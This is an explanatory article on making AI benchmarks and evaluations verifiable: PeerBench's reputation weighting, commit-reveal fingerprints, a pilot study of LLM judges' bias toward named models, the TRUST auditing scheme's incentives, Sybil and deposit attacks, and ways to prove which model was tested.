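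The weighting formula can favour a contributor's reputation over the quality of a test. Reputation is the running total of the quality of a contributor's tests plus some bonuses, so 200 tests graded 1 are enough to reach the maximum. After that, a test that reviewers grade 0 has a weight of 0.6, while a newcomer's test graded 0.8 has a weight of only 0.56. Even a test graded −0.8 from the established contributor counts a little. The formula should probably be changed, and Wohnig and colleagues describe it as open to change.

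Reviewers' reputations depend on how closely their grades match the consensus, and they can see each other's grades for the same test. A lazy reviewer can do well by copying, while the only reviewer to notice a wrong answer may lose reputation. Hiding the grades until everyone has submitted would prevent copying, but reviewers could still lose reputation for correctly disagreeing with the others.

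PeerBench also has a timing problem. If a company's second model takes a test that its first model took a month earlier, the company may already have the questions. Giving all models a new secret test at the same time would avoid this, but developers would have to wait for the next test and contributors would have to keep writing new questions. Wohnig and colleagues want to offer both simultaneous tests and immediate scores, though their prototype favours immediate scores.

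Some of this exists. Forest AI's *AI Validation Infrastructure*, a company web page, lists PeerBench as live and open source, and Pkg Stats' *peerbench* shows version 0.0.12 of a software kit for building benchmarks, with 426 downloads. Other parts are still proposals. Wohnig and colleagues want every model to run in the same sealed environment, but in the prototype the models stay on outside servers and receive the questions there. Deposits that members would lose for misconduct are part of what they call an "ideal workflow". The main paper reports no experiments on whether reviewers catch bad tests or whether the questions stay secret.

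Forest AI's chief executive and chief technology officer helped write the paper. The company sells private evaluation data and testing services, so it could gain if people lose confidence in open benchmarks.

### Committing to a score before seeing the name

These systems make fingerprints with a hash function, which turns any data into a short string. The same data always produce the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data that produce the same string.

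Commit-reveal uses such a fingerprint to fix a judgement before anyone else can see it. Suppose a judge gives an anonymous answer 7 out of 10. The judge picks a long random string, puts the 7 in front of it, and publishes only the fingerprint of the two together. The organiser then reveals which model wrote the answer. After that, the judge publishes the 7 and the random string, and anyone can recalculate the fingerprint. If it matches, the judge had settled on the 7 before the organiser revealed the name. To claim a 9 instead, the judge would need another string that, with the 9 in front, produced the same fingerprint, which isn't feasible to find.

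The random string keeps the score secret in the meantime. Without it, anyone could calculate the fingerprints of all the scores from 0 to 10 and see which one matched.

A dishonest judge could still publish two fingerprints for the same answer, one for a 7 and one for a 9, and later reveal whichever score suited them. They could also refuse to reveal an inconvenient score. This is selective disclosure again, so the rules have to allow only one fingerprint per answer and penalise judges who don't reveal the score behind it.

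Everyone must also be able to check that the fingerprint came before the name. Pardasani and Singh use a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single operator can quietly change an old entry. They demonstrated their system on Anvil, a program that developers use to simulate a blockchain. This shows that the steps work, but not that independent parties would keep the record. A small group of evaluators may not need a blockchain. If three universities each posted the fingerprint with a date, a judge would have to persuade all three to falsify the date.

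Evaluators could use fingerprints for other things right away. AISI, for example, could publish a fingerprint of its written test plan before it starts work on a model, then publish the plan with the results. Readers could confirm that the plan had not changed, and the developer wouldn't learn it in advance. Evaluators could do the same with secret scoring formulas. Arena could publish a fingerprint of each vote every night, then reveal a sample of votes that a public lottery picked afterwards, so it couldn't choose a convenient one.

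### Do judges score a name or an answer?

Pardasani and Singh tested whether LLM judges change their scores when they are told which model wrote an answer. Three models answered 58 questions, half of them factual and half about politics or preferences. Seven models, including those three, then scored the stored answers twice, once without the name of the model that wrote them and once with it. No model scored its own answers, so there were 18 pairs of judge and answering model.

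Pardasani and Singh report their largest statistically significant effects on questions about the international contest over computer chips. When told that the Indian model Sarvam M had written the answers, GLM 5.1 scored them 7 points higher on average, and Qwen3 32B scored them 5.2 points higher. They call this "strong evidence of content-specific identity bias."

The paper doesn't state how many chip questions there were or what scale the judges used. Across all 29 political and preference questions, GLM's bonus for Sarvam shrinks to 2.7 points, which could easily be chance, and Qwen's becomes a penalty of 0.6. The paper's definition of the gap is also confusing, because a positive number means a penalty for being named in the formula but a bonus in the text.

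They also ran many comparisons without correcting for the number. With 18 pairs and the usual 5 percent threshold, about one pair should look significant even if names make no difference. One did on the factual questions, and two did on the political and preference questions. If the comparisons were independent, two or more would look significant by chance about 23 percent of the time. A standard correction for 18 comparisons would require a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed arising by chance, below 0.0028. The smallest they report is 0.0033, from only nine questions.

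Pardasani and Singh call the study a pilot and say it needs repeating with more questions. The study neither establishes nor rules out a bias towards familiar names. Blind judging is still worthwhile because hiding a name takes almost no effort, but it won't stop a judge from recognising a model's style or preferring answers that resemble the judge's own.

### Paying auditors to agree

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) relies more on financial incentives. It splits a model's written reasoning into pieces and sends them to programs, LLM judges and human experts, who vote on whether each piece is sound. Unlike PeerBench's reviewers, these auditors vote by commit-reveal, locking in their votes before any are revealed, so they can't copy one another. They also put down a deposit, which they lose for that round if they don't reveal their vote.

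The framework by Huang, Tan and colleagues includes a design for a leaderboard. Whoever supplies a test publishes its fingerprint, and each developer registers the fingerprint of the model file it wants tested. Several independent computers put the questions to the model, and auditors judge the answers without knowing which model produced them. The results go on a permanent public ledger, and a score becomes invalid if the developer withdraws its model. The researchers report that the framework was 72.4 percent accurate at auditing reasoning, 4 to 18 points better than other methods, but they report no results for the leaderboard.

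The payments are supposed to make honesty profitable. In one example, an auditor earns 6 units for a correct vote and has up to a 50 percent chance of losing 8 for an incorrect one. An honest human who is wrong 30 percent of the time would earn at least

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 units

per vote on average, while someone who always votes wrongly would lose money.

But the system counts a vote as correct if it agrees with the consensus. If most auditors believe a confident but false claim, they get paid, and the one who spots the error may lose money. The calculation also assumes that auditors make independent mistakes. Huang, Tan and colleagues suggest using LLM judges from different model families, but even those judges generally don't make independent mistakes. They also mix in questions with known answers, which is a more promising safeguard because, on those questions at least, the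 system can check votes against the correct answers.

### What a perfect record leaves open

Huang, Tan and colleagues present cryptographic verification as an alternative to trusting a platform's operator. It removes the need to trust that nobody altered the record later. But an unaltered record can still contain a bad test, and somebody still has to run the system. PeerBench's central server, for example, admits members, assigns reviewers and responds to misconduct.

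A fingerprint of an answer key can show that the key hasn't changed, but not that its answers are correct. The best remedy is to let experts see some of the questions. If 18 of a test's 100 questions had errors, a random sample of ten would include at least one faulty question 88 percent of the time, and the evaluator could keep the other 90 secret. Publishing the whole test later allows a fuller check, but people may have relied on the score for months by then.

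Commit-reveal stops a judge from changing a score unnoticed, but it doesn't show that the judge is competent. Questions with known answers can expose a bad judge, as long as the judge can't tell which questions those are. For questions without agreed answers, such as whether the remaining risk is acceptable, readers still have to decide whose judgement to trust.

One person may also control many accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. PeerBench checks credentials, but a university can issue thousands of email addresses. If 10 percent of PeerBench's reviewers were fake accounts, at least two of a test's three reviewers would be fake about 3 percent of the time. If 30 percent were fake, that would rise to 22 percent. Checking everyone's passport would be more effective, but many people would refuse, and it wouldn't stop anyone from paying real people to vote a certain way.

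TRUST gives more influence to auditors with larger deposits, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting the same money among ten accounts. But this favours rich auditors in two ways, because an auditor with double the deposit is about twice as likely to get a place and has a vote that counts double. If honest auditors had deposited $10 million in total, a company that deposited $20 million would hold two thirds of the money, about the share of votes needed to approve a result. Honest auditors who disagreed would then risk losing their deposits. Huang, Tan and colleagues propose a cap on deposits, but it works only if the company can't open more accounts, so the system still has to check identities.

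Finally, the tested model may not be the one people use. Fingerprints solve much of this problem for models that anyone can download. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick would have failed such a check. The fingerprint would also have to cover settings and standing instructions, since these can change how a model behaves. A fingerprint wouldn't show that a developer had privately tested 27 versions before registering one, unless every test had to go through the same ledger.

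For a closed model, outsiders have no file to compare with the fingerprint. One option is a zero-knowledge proof, which would let a developer prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. Pardasani and Singh report that one such system, zkLLM, takes about 15 minutes per proof. Google's *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions, and running each six times gives 3,264 answers. At one proof per answer, proving them all would take about 34 days on one machine, and long answers may add to that.

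Secure hardware would be faster than a proof. Special chips can sign a statement of which software they ran, though readers then have to trust the chip's maker. Either method could confirm which model was tested, but a company could switch to another model the next day. To rule that out, users would need a proof or a signed statement with every answer.
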